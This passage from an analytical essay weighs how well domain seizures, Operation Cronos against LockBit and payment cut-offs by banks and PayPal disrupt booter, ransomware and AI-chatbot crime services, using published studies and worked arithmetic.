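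The period before the seizures was also a poor baseline. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks were already 40 per cent below expectation in the eight weeks after the Mirai sentence, which ended almost exactly when the seizures took place, and 32 per cent below expectation afterwards. On those figures, attacks would have been slightly higher after the seizures than in the weeks before, so a simple before-and-after comparison would find no fall. This can't be the whole explanation, because the booters' own counters dropped sharply straight after the operation.

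Collier and colleagues suggest a related reason, which is that the other study covered only four months, too short a time to show the usual pattern of attacks for that time of year. Most likely, booter customers launched fewer attacks, with the drop mainly in small ones, while the victims of large attacks through time servers got no relief. An operation against booters can reduce booter attacks without making big targets noticeably safer.

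### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

Four years later police tried again on a much larger scale. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then running. American police arrested six people and British police arrested one. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters. Nine of those booters had already lost domains in December.

Vu and colleagues had unusually good data on the aftermath because they had helped police test and rank the booters beforehand. They also hosted the notice that replaced seized sites, so they could log every visit.

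#### Who came back

After the December seizures, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of those within 19 hours. Most returned at almost the same web address with a different ending. Operators wiped their records for safety, asked customers to register again and gave them extra days to make up for the downtime. Some had bought spare domains in advance.

The other 23 never returned. Two of those operators gave up openly, offering their domains and source code for sale or looking for freelance work, and the rest closed quietly. One operator wrote the day after the seizures that the income was risky and that more police action was coming. These closures support the premise that some operators quit, but several booters had closed voluntarily in the weeks before the seizures, so some of the 23 might have closed anyway. An operator who sells his source code also makes it easier for somebody else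 to enter the market.

All 11 booters that police seized in May came back. Nine of them belonged to operators who had already rebuilt once. The December operation had removed the less committed operators, so those left in May were the most willing to carry on. The median time from registering a new domain to having a working site also fell from eight hours to two. Operators had become less dependent on American companies. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88 per cent in December to 69 per cent in May.

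#### What rebuilding cost them

An operator could set up a new site in a few hours, but getting the customers back was much harder. Together, the seized sites had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks after the December seizures, the revived sites drew about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90 per cent, although the rounded visit counts work out at 75 to 80.

Part of that loss comes from the booters that never reopened, because the comparison sets the 25 that did against all 48. If those 25 had drawn an average share of the earlier visits, they would have had about 11,700 a day, and a drop to 5,000 would be a loss of 57 per cent. That would still badly hurt a small business, and it is the best evidence for the premise that rebuilding is costly.

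The seizures also disrupted the wholesale trade, where ten of the seized booters received 97 per cent of automated attack orders. Within a week of the December seizures, the number of programs and people sending these orders fell from more than 1,200 a day to about 100. Some customers never noticed the seizures, including one, probably a reseller, who was still sending hundreds of orders a day to a seized booter months later.

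#### What happened to attacks

Vu and colleagues used four records of attacks. Two come from networks of decoys and one from NETSCOUT, a company that protects networks against such attacks. The fourth is the running total that most booters display on their sites. Booters' reflection attacks mainly use a type of traffic called UDP, so the researchers analysed UDP separately from TCP, the other main type, where they could. The table gives the rough weekly number of attacks before and after the December seizures. It also gives the falls that the researchers attributed, using a model, to the seizures and to the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown.

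| Record of attacks | Before | After | Fall after the seizures | Fall at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% | 37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% | No significant change |
| NETSCOUT, UDP | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% | 18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP | 300,000 | 240,000 | No significant change | 20% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% | No significant change |

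The researchers summarise the effect as a cut of 20 to 40 per cent in attacks worldwide. The modelled falls range from 13 to 43 per cent for the records in which they were significant. They are generally smaller than the raw falls because the model attributes some of the drop to season and trend. The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for the Cambridge decoys runs from a fall of 3 per cent to a fall of 62 per cent.

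The main reason for caution is the Christmas column, where the falls in the Cambridge and NETSCOUT records are about the same size as those after the seizures. But all four records show a significant fall after the seizures, and in the other two it was larger than the Christmas fall, so the police probably did have an effect. Vu and colleagues treat the measured fall as an upper bound on that effect. British police were also running fake booters at the time to unsettle buyers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the seizures.

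The fall, whatever its size, lasted about six weeks at most. By February 2023 the Cambridge decoys were recording more attacks than before the operation. The May seizures had no significant effect in any of the records.

#### The booters that survived

The trade was concentrated, as the first premise requires, but the police failed to exploit this. Two booters accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, and both survived the December and May operations. Police had left two booters out of the December seizures, one because the test attacks on it did not work and the other because its domain and hosting were outside the United States. These may be the same two, but Vu and colleagues do not name them.

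In 2019 Collier and colleagues predicted that taking down one booter would be especially disruptive because it held 60 per cent of the market. Nobody has yet tested that prediction, because the seizures of 2022 and 2023 mostly removed booters in the smaller half of the market.

Unlike the survivor of 2018, these survivors did not absorb the displaced customers and kept growing at about their earlier pace. The market recovered through new small booters, none of which became large. A concentrated market is therefore a good target for police only if they can reach the biggest sellers. If they cannot, seizing the other sites makes room for newcomers.

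### What a six-week fall is worth over a year

A fall of 30 per cent sounds large, but a year has 52 weeks. Suppose that an operation cuts attacks by a share $c$ and that the effect fades evenly to nothing over $T$ weeks. The average cut during those weeks is $c/2$, and the average over the whole year is

$$\frac{c}{2} \times \frac{T}{52}$$

If an operation cuts the market by 30 per cent and the effect fades evenly to zero over six weeks, the average cut over a year is 0.15 × 6/52, or 1.7 per cent. If police could repeat the operation every six weeks with the same effect, the average would be 15 per cent. If the effect instead holds steady and then stops, as the model assumes for the falls of 2016 and 2018, the average is $c \times T/52$, where $c$ is the initial cut and $T$ is the number of weeks it lasts.

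| Pattern | Average cut over a year |
|---|---|
| 30% fading over 6 weeks, once | 1.7% |
| 30% fading over 6 weeks, twice | 3.5% |
| 30% fading over 6 weeks, repeated every 6 weeks | 15% |
| 32% for 10 weeks, once, as after December 2018 | 6% |
| 30% for 13 weeks, once, as after the HackForums ban | 7.5% |

Achieving the 15 per cent would take nearly nine operations a year. The two large booter seizures were 20 weeks apart, which Vu and colleagues thought was fast compared with the four years before the first. The next mass seizure they record, of 27 booters, came in December 2024. For each operation, investigators must buy test attacks, collect evidence and get domain companies to cooperate. It's also doubtful that the ninth operation would work as well as the first, since the second had no measurable effect.

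The yearly average misses some of the benefit because police usually act just before Christmas, when young people are at home and both gaming and attacks increase. The calculation also assumes that the market returns to its earlier path. If it only resumes growing from a lower level, the gain lasts longer. At the 1 per cent weekly growth of 2016 to 2019, ten weeks without growth would leave the market about 9 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, even after growth resumed. However, the attacks recorded in early 2023 suggest that booters caught up.

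Vu and colleagues also argue that seizures can be worthwhile without eliminating a market. Each one makes the services harder to find, less reliable and more tiresome to run, and a market that only skilled and determined people can use would be better than one any teenager can use. That is a reasonable aim, but the attack counts do not show that the booter market has reached that point.

### EvilTokens

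In September 2026 Microsoft used the same methods against EvilTokens, a criminal service built around a chatbot. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes it as one of the top services selling phishing to other criminals. On 15 September Microsoft and its partners, acting on a federal court order, seized 50 websites and disabled more than 175 supporting domains (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*), though Greig (2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*) puts the number of domains at 150. On 18 September the Metropolitan Police arrested two men in the London area whom Microsoft had identified as the operators, and later released them on bail.

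EvilTokens customers sent emails that tricked people into approving a login on a real Microsoft page, which gave the customers access to their victims' mailboxes. The service's chatbot then read each mailbox, identified who could authorise payments and suggested whom to impersonate. Greig reports that the service used several AI models, and that Microsoft called OpenAI an important partner in the operation against it but would not name the other AI platforms. Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 mailboxes at over 10,000 organisations. It could match only 13 complaints to the FBI with the service, but the losses in those came to about $1.7 million, an average of some $130,000 each.

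The service charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month, ten times the monthly price of WormGPT 4. According to Kapko, about 1,000 criminals used it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in revenue from more than 1,000 deposits up to June 2026, nearly 40 times the highest estimate of WormGPT's revenue.

The deposits also give an idea of what the takedown cost the operators. If every deposit was either a joining fee $j$ or a month's subscription $s$, then

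$$j + s = 1{,}000, \qquad 1{,}500j + 500s = 1{,}100{,}000$$

which gives about 600 joining fees and 400 monthly payments. Joining fees would then have supplied around $900,000 of the $1.1 million. A business like that depends on newcomers who are willing to pay $1,500 before they get anything. Criminals who have just seen a service vanish and its alleged operators arrested have good reason not to pay that to a successor.

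EvilTokens therefore fits the argument for seizures better than most chatbot sellers do. It had many customers, two main operators whom police could reach, and many websites that the crime itself depended on. Combining seizures with arrests is also useful. Collier and colleagues left open whether a takedown needs arrests to have its full effect, but noted that arrests should stop the same operator from reopening the next day.

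No one has yet measured what happened to this kind of phishing afterwards. Gazinformservice's *Эксперт ARKTIS* (2026), a blog post of 25 November by a Russian company that sells security monitoring, reports that the security firm VMRay had observed residual EvilTokens activity that month. The post gives no volumes. It repeats the figure of more than 12,000 mailboxes, but that is Microsoft's number from September, so it is not evidence of growth since then. The activity could come from customers who kept parts of the software, from a copy, or from operators the police did not arrest. Microsoft's court filings refer to five more people, allegedly support staff and users, whom it has not identified. The remaining activity could be the beginning of a rebound or the last of the old business.

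*Microsoft Seizes YAM Store and Phishing Kit Domains* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft seized domains linked to three more services, which had enabled more than a billion malicious messages since January. It acted with Health-ISAC, a health-sector security group that had also joined the EvilTokens lawsuit. In June, according to Greig, Microsoft had dismantled hundreds of servers and domains belonging to gangs that spread malware. Three operations in five months is close to the pace implied by the yearly sum, but each one hit different services. Their combined effect depends on how many customers those services share.

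Microsoft's action against EvilTokens was its 40th court-authorised disruption and its first against what it calls an "end-to-end AI-enabled cybercrime service". EvilTokens was a complete phishing business, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of seizing a site that sells only an uncensored model. The best-documented closures of plain chatbot services had other causes. WormGPT's developer gave up after Krebs published his name, and OpenAI stopped WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT by retiring the models they ran on. WormGPT's closure supports the premise that exposure makes some operators quit, and it took no court order. But other sellers were soon using the name, and a wrapper is even easier to rebuild than a booter, since its operator has no reflectors to find and can rent the model again from a new account.

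## The case for breaking trust between ransomware groups and their affiliates

A booter operator can have a seized site running again within hours because he works mostly alone. A ransomware group is harder to rebuild because it depends on affiliates to carry out the attacks. If police can persuade affiliates that the group will expose them or fail to earn them money, setting up a new server won't bring them back. The main test of this idea is Operation Cronos, which Britain's National Crime Agency led against the group LockBit in February 2024.

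### How an affiliate programme works

The core group, or operator, runs a control panel where affiliates prepare their attacks and a leak site where it publishes data stolen from victims who don't pay. Affiliates copy a victim's data before locking the files, and often negotiate the ransom themselves. They usually keep 80 per cent of the ransom and the operator takes 20, according to *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, a study of LockBit's business by Gray, Manatova and colleagues.

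In most programmes the victim pays the operator, so the affiliate has to trust the operator to pass on his share. To attract recruits, LockBit let affiliates set the ransom, receive it in their own cryptocurrency wallets and then send LockBit its 20 per cent. The operator kept the decryptor, the program that unlocks the files, until his commission arrived. Affiliates even had to send the administrator any files they wanted to unlock as a free sample, and he sometimes took until the next day to return them.

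LockBit recruited on Russian-language forums from January 2020, when its administrator, known as LockBitSupp, said he cared about the quality of affiliates, not quantity. Forums restricted ransomware adverts after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, in May 2021. Other leading groups became more secretive, but LockBitSupp gave interviews and paid people $1,000 to get a tattoo of the LockBit logo.

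A well-known name also helps a group in negotiations, because victims have to guess whether the criminals will send a working decryptor. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues point out in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* that a group that changes its name has reason to announce the change. Otherwise, doubtful victims would pay less while it rebuilt its reputation.

A simple model shows why the name matters to affiliates too. Suppose that doing without the decryptor would cost a victim $D$, and that the victim puts the chance of receiving a working one at $g$. The victim will pay at most $gD$, of which the affiliate keeps 80 per cent. If the affiliate worked alone, he would keep everything, but victims would trust him less, with probability $a$. He earns more alone if

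$$aD > 0.8\,gD, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a > 0.8\,g$$

If victims think the group is 90 per cent likely to keep its promise, a lone attacker needs them to think he is at least 72 per cent likely to keep his. If bad publicity cuts the group's figure to 50 per cent, he needs only 40 per cent. Lone attackers have had the tools since September 2022, when somebody leaked the program that builds LockBit's ransomware.

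Affiliates can also move to another group, and some operators offer better terms to attract them. This makes a group vulnerable if its affiliates lose confidence in it, but it also means the group can collapse without them giving up crime.

### What police did to LockBit

At about 8 p.m. GMT on 19 February 2024, Trend Micro saw several LockBit sites go down. An hour later they were back, with a notice that the National Crime Agency controlled them.

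Police controlled the affiliates' panel and the leak site, and had LockBit's source code and records of who had worked with it, according to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*, published the next day. They had also seized the infrastructure of LockBit's tool for stealing data, spread across three countries, and taken down 28 servers belonging to affiliates. Two people were under arrest in Poland and Ukraine, and police and their partners had frozen more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. The agency also had over 1,000 decryption keys, so it could help some victims recover their files without paying.

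It then used the panel and the leak site to address LockBit's people. TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* reports that affiliates who logged in found a message that greeted them by user name and wished them a nice day. The National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos* describes how officers redesigned the leak site, where LockBit had threatened its victims, and used it to publish daily articles about the group's operations. They also published a list of its affiliates, and closed the site at the end of the week.

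On 7 May the agency named LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned him, and the Americans offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Police used the leak site again on 1 October to announce more arrests. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* reports that one was of a man police identified as a LockBit developer, arrested at France's request while he was on holiday.

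The May announcement, the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, also gave victims reasons not to pay. LockBit had not routinely deleted stolen data after payment, and some of its decryptors had failed. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised and claimed to have expelled him, but he remained an affiliate, built 127 attacks and entered 50 negotiations.

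The agency counted 194 LockBit affiliates up to February 2024. Of these, 148 had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims, but 39 of the negotiators appeared never to have received a ransom. Together with the 75 who never negotiated, this means up to 114 affiliates had paid thousands to join and earned nothing. By May, the number of active affiliates had fallen to 69, and the monthly average of LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent.

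The drop from 194 to 69 exaggerates the damage, because the first figure includes everyone who joined over about two years and the second covers fewer than three months. Some of the 194 had probably stopped long before the police operation. The fall in British attacks is better evidence, though it covers one country for a short time, and the agency was judging its own operation.

### Who joined the rebuilt programme

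On 7 May 2025, exactly a year after police named Khoroshev, someone broke into a LockBit affiliate panel and published its database. The intruder left the message "Don't do crime CRIME IS BAD xoxo from Prague". The records covered 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025.

LockBit had opened this "lite" panel for newcomers with adverts that promised a Lamborghini. Anyone could join for a low fee of $777 without vetting, which Gray and colleagues suggest was a way to replace experienced affiliates who had left. Of the 72 registrations the database marked as paid, 43 were in Bitcoin and 29 in Monero, which the researchers could not trace. They found only ten of the Bitcoin payments on the public ledger. LockBit may have waived or deferred some fees. The security company Gen Digital, which also counted ten paid entries, thought that some of the other registrants might already have been affiliates.

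Few affiliates earned anything. Eighteen victims paid $2.46 million in total, but one of them paid $2.1 million of that, and the other 17 payments averaged about $20,000. Victims' complaints suggest that LockBit's promises were no more reliable than before. The database contains 4,423 messages with 208 victims, and Cisco Talos' *Xoxo to Prague* mentions long conversations about files that could not be recovered and requests for refunds.

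Gray and colleagues conclude that the share of attacks ending in payment fell from 54 per cent before Cronos to 11.5 per cent afterwards. But the first figure is a share of affiliates (80 of the 148 who built attacks received a ransom), while the second is a share of attacks (18 payments out of 156 successful attacks). The table counts affiliates in both periods.

| | Up to February 2024 | Lite panel, December 2024 to April 2025 |
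|---|---|---|
| Registered affiliates | 194 | 75 |
| Built an attack | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Received a ransom | 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

Even this comparison is unfair to the later group, whose members had at most 4.3 months to earn something, while the earlier group had up to two years. If 13.3 per cent of affiliates got their first ransom every 4.3 months, the share after 24 months would be

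$$1 - (1 - 0.133)^{24/4.3} \approx 0.55$$

That is higher than the 41 per cent before Cronos. The true figure is probably lower, since many beginners give up after a few weeks, but the shares alone don't show that affiliates were doing worse.

LockBit's income is better evidence of decline. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a report by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, attributes $252.4 million to LockBit over three years, or about $7 million a month. The lite panel brought in about $0.6 million a month. Searchlight Cyber notes that Khoroshev's group kept a fuller panel for proven hackers, so the lite panel's figure probably excludes LockBit's best earners. But Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, also found that payments to LockBit fell by 79 per cent in the second half of 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments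 Decreased by 35% in 2024*.

LockBit nonetheless stayed active throughout 2024, according to *Inside LockBit* (2025), another study of the leaked database. Hackread reports in *LockBit Leak Shows Affiliates Use Pressure Tactics, Rarely Get Paid* that many user names police had published reappeared in the leak, and infers that the core team and leading affiliates had stayed. If so, exposure did not frighten everyone away, though a matching user name doesn't prove that the same person was using it.

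In September 2025 LockBit launched a new version and asked recruits for a deposit of about $500. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* identified more than 15 victims. LockBitSupp also asked to return to XSS, a Russian-language forum that had banned him, but its members voted against readmitting him. The vote is a sign that other criminals distrusted him, though Cronos may not have been the cause.

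Even so, the damage to LockBit lasted much longer than the effect of the 2022 booter seizures, which Vu and colleagues put at about six weeks. But that figure is for attacks across the whole booter trade, so the equivalent measure for Cronos is its effect on ransomware as a whole.

### Ransom payments since 2023

The table combines figures from FinCEN and Chainalysis, as reported by CyberScoop, The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. FinCEN adds up suspicious transactions that American financial institutions report, including attempted payments. Chainalysis adds up money reaching wallets that it has linked to ransomware, and revises its totals as it links more wallets.

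| Year | Payments, Chainalysis | Payments, FinCEN | Incidents, FinCEN | Victims who paid, Chainalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | $1.1 billion | 1,512 | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $813 million, later $892 million | $734 million | 1,476 | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million, may reach $900 million | Not covered | Not covered | 28.8% |

Chainalysis and FinCEN both show a large fall in payments in 2024, though FinCEN's count of incidents fell by only 2 per cent. The 8 per cent fall Chainalysis reported for 2025 is much less certain, because it compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. The first estimates for the two years are almost the same, and if the 2025 total reaches $900 million, it will be slightly above the 2024 total. There is no full-year total for 2026 yet.

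Claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent in 2025. Total income is the number of victims times the share who pay times the average payment, so the Chainalysis figures imply that

$$\frac{0.92}{1.5 \times 0.45} \approx 1.36$$

where 0.92 is the change in total payments and 0.45 the change in the share of victims who paid. About a third fewer victims paid, but they paid 36 per cent more on average. The median payment rose much faster, from $12,738 to $59,556, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, which suggests that many small payments disappeared.

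The victim counts are the weakest part of this calculation. Gizmodo's *A Lot of People Just Refused to Make Ransomware Payments in 2024* reports Chainalysis's own warning that leak sites are full of invented and repeated claims, which make the share of victims who paid look too low. Estimates of that share also vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands*, from early 2025, cites a survey in which 51 per cent of victims had paid and an incident-response firm's estimate that around 30 per cent of negotiations ended in payment.

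### How much was the police's doing

Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, distinguish an operation's effect on the targeted group from its effect on the wider trade. Cronos clearly hurt LockBit. Its effect on the trade is harder to isolate, because another large group, ALPHV (also called BlackCat), disappeared at about the same time. American authorities had disrupted ALPHV in December 2023, and in 2024 its operators apparently staged an exit scam, disappearing with money they owed to affiliates.

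FinCEN's totals allow a rough estimate. Suppose that LockBit and ALPHV earned everything that FinCEN attributes to them in the 26 months to February 2024. LockBit would have been taking about $9.7 million a month and ALPHV, with $395.3 million in all, about $15.2 million. If LockBit then lost 80 per cent of its income for the last ten months of the year, ALPHV lost all of its income, and no other group picked up their victims, the losses would be

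$$0.8 \times 9.7 \times 10 \approx 78 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 15.2 \times 10 = 152$$

million dollars. Payments fell by about $366 million that year, so LockBit's decline would account for about a fifth of the fall and ALPHV's for about two-fifths. Both groups may have been earning more than their average by late 2023, which would raise these shares, and rivals surely took over some of the victims, which would lower them. On this estimate, operators who apparently robbed their own partners reduced payments about twice as much as Cronos did, although the earlier police action may have pushed them into it.

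The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole fall to Cronos. Payments rose slightly in the first half of 2024 and dropped by about 35 per cent only after July, according to CyberScoop. Affiliates may have taken months to leave, but other causes may also have contributed during that time.

Victims were already becoming less willing to pay before Cronos. Chainalysis put the share who paid at 78.9 per cent in 2022, and the steepest drop came in 2025. Google Cloud attributes the decline in ransomware profits to several causes, including better security, better recovery, police action and quarrels between criminals. An organisation with good backups has less need of a decryptor, whoever offers it. Police action can strengthen this trend, since a company that knows LockBit kept stolen data after payment has less reason to pay for deletion, but nobody has measured how many victims refused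 for that reason.

### Where the affiliates go

The main objection to this approach is that affiliates can take their skills elsewhere when a group collapses. Google Cloud reports that the established groups Qilin and Akira filled the gap left by LockBit, ALPHV and others, and that leak sites listed a record number of victims in 2025. Akira already had more incidents in FinCEN's data for 2022 to 2024 than any other group.

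Defenders of the approach reply that a scattered trade earns less. Akira's 376 incidents were worth about $120.9 million and averaged $320,000 each, compared with about $715,000 for LockBit and $1.1 million for ALPHV. But the median incident was worth roughly $160,000 for both Akira and LockBit, so the difference between their averages comes from a few very large payments. A group without a long record may find it harder to get those, which would fit the argument about reputation.

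Other evidence from 2024 supports the reply. SANS, which trains security staff, cites data from the incident-response firm Coveware showing that the median payment fell by around 45 per cent in the last quarter. An expert quoted by Gizmodo said that the market "never returned to the previous status quo" after LockBit and ALPHV collapsed. The evidence for 2025 is mixed. The median payment rose sharply, but income per claimed attack fell by between a third and two-fifths. Chainalysis welcomed the fall in income as "more work for less for attackers". It is less good for victims, because organisations that refuse to pay still have to rebuild their systems, and there may have been more of them.

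The best academic evidence on whether ransomware groups recover from action by the authorities comes from Meurs and colleagues, who collected 12,250 victims' names from the leak sites of 134 groups. Seventeen of the groups were still active when police or other authorities acted against them. Eight carried on, usually posting fewer victims than before, while seven stopped and two adopted a new name. Groups stopped most often after authorities took down their leak site, although nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts interviewed for the study had thought such takedowns were only symbolic.

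Arresting only affiliates had mixed results. Egregor stopped operating after police arrested some of its affiliates in February 2021, but LockBit continued after one of its affiliates was arrested in June 2023. The researchers recommend frequent small operations of different kinds over a single large one.

These results are tentative because they cover only 17 groups, and some of the seven might have stopped anyway. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain in 2022 lasted only 70 days. They tracked groups rather than individuals, so an affiliate who moved to a rival would not show up as displacement. Their data end on 4 March 2024, two weeks after Cronos, which is too soon to judge its effect. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* reports similar results, but they come from Meurs's own doctoral research,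 so they are not independent confirmation.

### Partners and subscribers

An affiliate needs his group's administrator to supply the decryptor he has promised a victim, and he needs victims to trust the group's name. He also needs the group to protect its records of his chats, victims and payments, which could help send him to prison. Operation Cronos undermined affiliates' confidence in all three.

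A chatbot subscriber gets his answer within seconds and risks little more than his fee. The seller may have recorded his requests, so a police message addressed to him by name might frighten him too. But he could then run a free model on his own computer, where no seller keeps records. Distrust is also less of a shock to him than to an affiliate, since buyers on the forums already expect some sellers to cheat them.

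Police also can't reduce a fraudster's income by discrediting the chatbot he uses, because the chatbot seller's reputation doesn't affect whether a company pays a false invoice.

The trade in stolen accounts is somewhat closer to an affiliate programme, because resellers need suppliers who keep coming back. The trader on the Exploit forum who buys cookies for Claude accounts is one such reseller. If police took over his bot and greeted each supplier by name, as they did with LockBit's affiliates, some would probably stop selling to him. But he pays little for each cookie, and those suppliers would only need to find another buyer.

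## The case for cutting off payments

A chatbot seller who works alone has no partners for police to turn against him, but he still has to collect money from strangers. He can replace a lost domain in minutes for a few dollars, but replacing an account that accepts card payments can take weeks, and few banks want customers like him. Banks and payment companies can also act without a court order by enforcing their own rules. The argument for this approach is that a few firms process payments for many criminal services, so a handful of refusals could do more damage than seizing dozens of websites.

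### The banks behind spam

When someone pays by card, the customer's bank sends the money through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank, known as the acquiring bank. If the seller disappears, the acquiring bank has to cover any refunds, so it is careful about which sellers it accepts and charges risky ones more.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion links, mostly from spam emails, between August and October 2010 and traced the websites behind them to 45 sales programmes for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76 of them, and the company that issued the cards gave the researchers records that identified the seller's bank each time.

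Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases, and three of them took payments for the goods advertised in more than 95 per cent of the spam. Domains cost less than a dollar in bulk and hosting as little as $30 a month, but the researchers found no one who would open a card account for such a seller in under five days. In another four months of ordering, they found only one new bank.

The 95 per cent is a share of spam, not of sales, and it assumes that every site in a programme used the same bank, which was true in all but two cases. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had identified the bottleneck but had not seen anyone close it.

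### What happened when banks closed accounts

In June 2011 Visa introduced tougher rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits. That November, owners of well-known brands began a campaign of complaints to the card networks about accounts used to sell fakes of their products. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 programmes for two years, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 orders, and the 429 that succeeded went through 30 banks. They also had the dates of about 170 complaints.

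Whenever an account stopped handling orders, the researchers checked where the programme's next payment went. The table compares accounts that had received a complaint with those that had not.

| Next payment to the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

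Complaints usually forced a programme to change banks, but they seldom stopped it from taking payments. The move was expensive, though. Banks often keep back 10 per cent of a risky seller's income for 90 to 180 days and can keep the money if they find a crime. At a steady monthly income of $R$ and a delay of six months, the bank is holding

$$0.10 \times 6 \times R = 0.6R$$

or more than half a month's income. McCoy and colleagues say the sum could exceed $1 million.

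Among software accounts, no successful order followed for six of the 16 that drew complaints, compared with eight of the 44 that drew none. Pharmacy accounts showed no such difference (four of 32, compared with 26 of 141). The software numbers are small enough for chance to explain the gap, but sellers' messages also suggest that complaints disrupted software sales. One programme told its advertisers in late November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon reported that all the software programmes had closed.

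McCoy and colleagues credit the persistence of one large software company. It pursued every programme and complained about each new account, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble. Two programmes escaped by dropping that company's products but still selling pirated copies of others'. Only a brand's owner could complain about a fake, and the other owners had not joined the campaign.

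Some pharmacies responded by telephoning new customers before charging them, or by demanding a scan of their identity documents, to keep out investigators making test purchases. This also kept out real customers, and one advertiser estimated that only about a tenth of his orders were going through. Other pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with a false category rose from about 10 per cent in 2010 to nearly 70 per cent in the last two months of the study. Some programmes that lost their card accounts tried PayPal and Bitcoin, without success.

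### PayPal and the booters

A typical booter earned a few thousand dollars a month, and card accounts for risky businesses cost $25,000 to $50,000 to set up, so most booters relied on PayPal. One of them, Asylum Stresser, received 99.4 per cent of its income through PayPal.

Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, worked with PayPal to test what would happen if booters' accounts kept closing. From 22 April to 7 June 2014 they monitored 60 booters and recorded which PayPal accounts each one used. They then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which investigated them, froze the money in them and looked for more accounts on its own. Their results cover the 23 booters that could accept PayPal at least half the time before the reporting began and used at least one account afterward.

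| 23 booters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal accounts used | 119 | 133 |
| Average life of an account | 7.8 days | 3.1 days |
| Time without a working PayPal account | 20% | 63% |

Seven of the 23 services closed. One left a notice on its front page blaming PayPal, whose shutdowns had forced the operators to pay for servers with their own money.

The figures also indicate how operators coped. If an account lasts $L$ days and takes $g$ days to replace, a booter can't take payments for a share of the time equal to

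$$\frac{g}{L+g}$$

When accounts lasted 7.8 days and the gap was 20 per cent, operators took about two days to replace an account. Had they kept up that pace, shorter account lives alone would have raised the gap to about 39 per cent. A gap of 63 per cent means that replacement took about five days on average, counting operators who had given up on PayPal.

Some operators hid their booter's name from PayPal by sending customers through an intermediate web page. Others asked customers to open a support ticket before paying, which made their PayPal accounts harder to find but put off buyers who wanted instant access. Most also began accepting Bitcoin. Many still kept opening PayPal accounts, though they expected to lose the accounts and the money in them. Karami and colleagues infer from this that Bitcoin alone must have brought in fewer customers.

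Lizard Stresser, which accepted only Bitcoin, fits that explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of its registered users ever paid, compared with 15 and 23 per cent at two booters that took PayPal. In 42 of its 225 support tickets, users asked to pay by PayPal. One wrote, "want to buy this ASAP but I don't have bitcoins". The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the Lizard Stresser data cover only two weeks, just after its operators made headlines by attacking Sony's and Microsoft's gaming networks, and many registered users may only have been curious.

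The study had no comparison group, and it followed the booters for less than two months after the reports began. Some of the seven might have closed anyway.

### How vDOS lost half its income

A hacker leaked the records of vDOS, the large booter whose database Krebs obtained, which made a longer test possible. In *Booted*, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy used its payments from July 2014 to July 2016. PayPal's action reached vDOS in August 2015.

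KrebsOnSecurity (2017) quotes the main results. In August 2015, PayPal income fell by $12,458 from its average of $28,523 over the previous five months. Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, or 71 per cent, which implies it had been about $9,000.

| Monthly income | Previous five months | August 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal | $28,500 | $16,100 |
| Bitcoin | $9,000 | $15,300 |
| Total | $37,500 | $31,400 |

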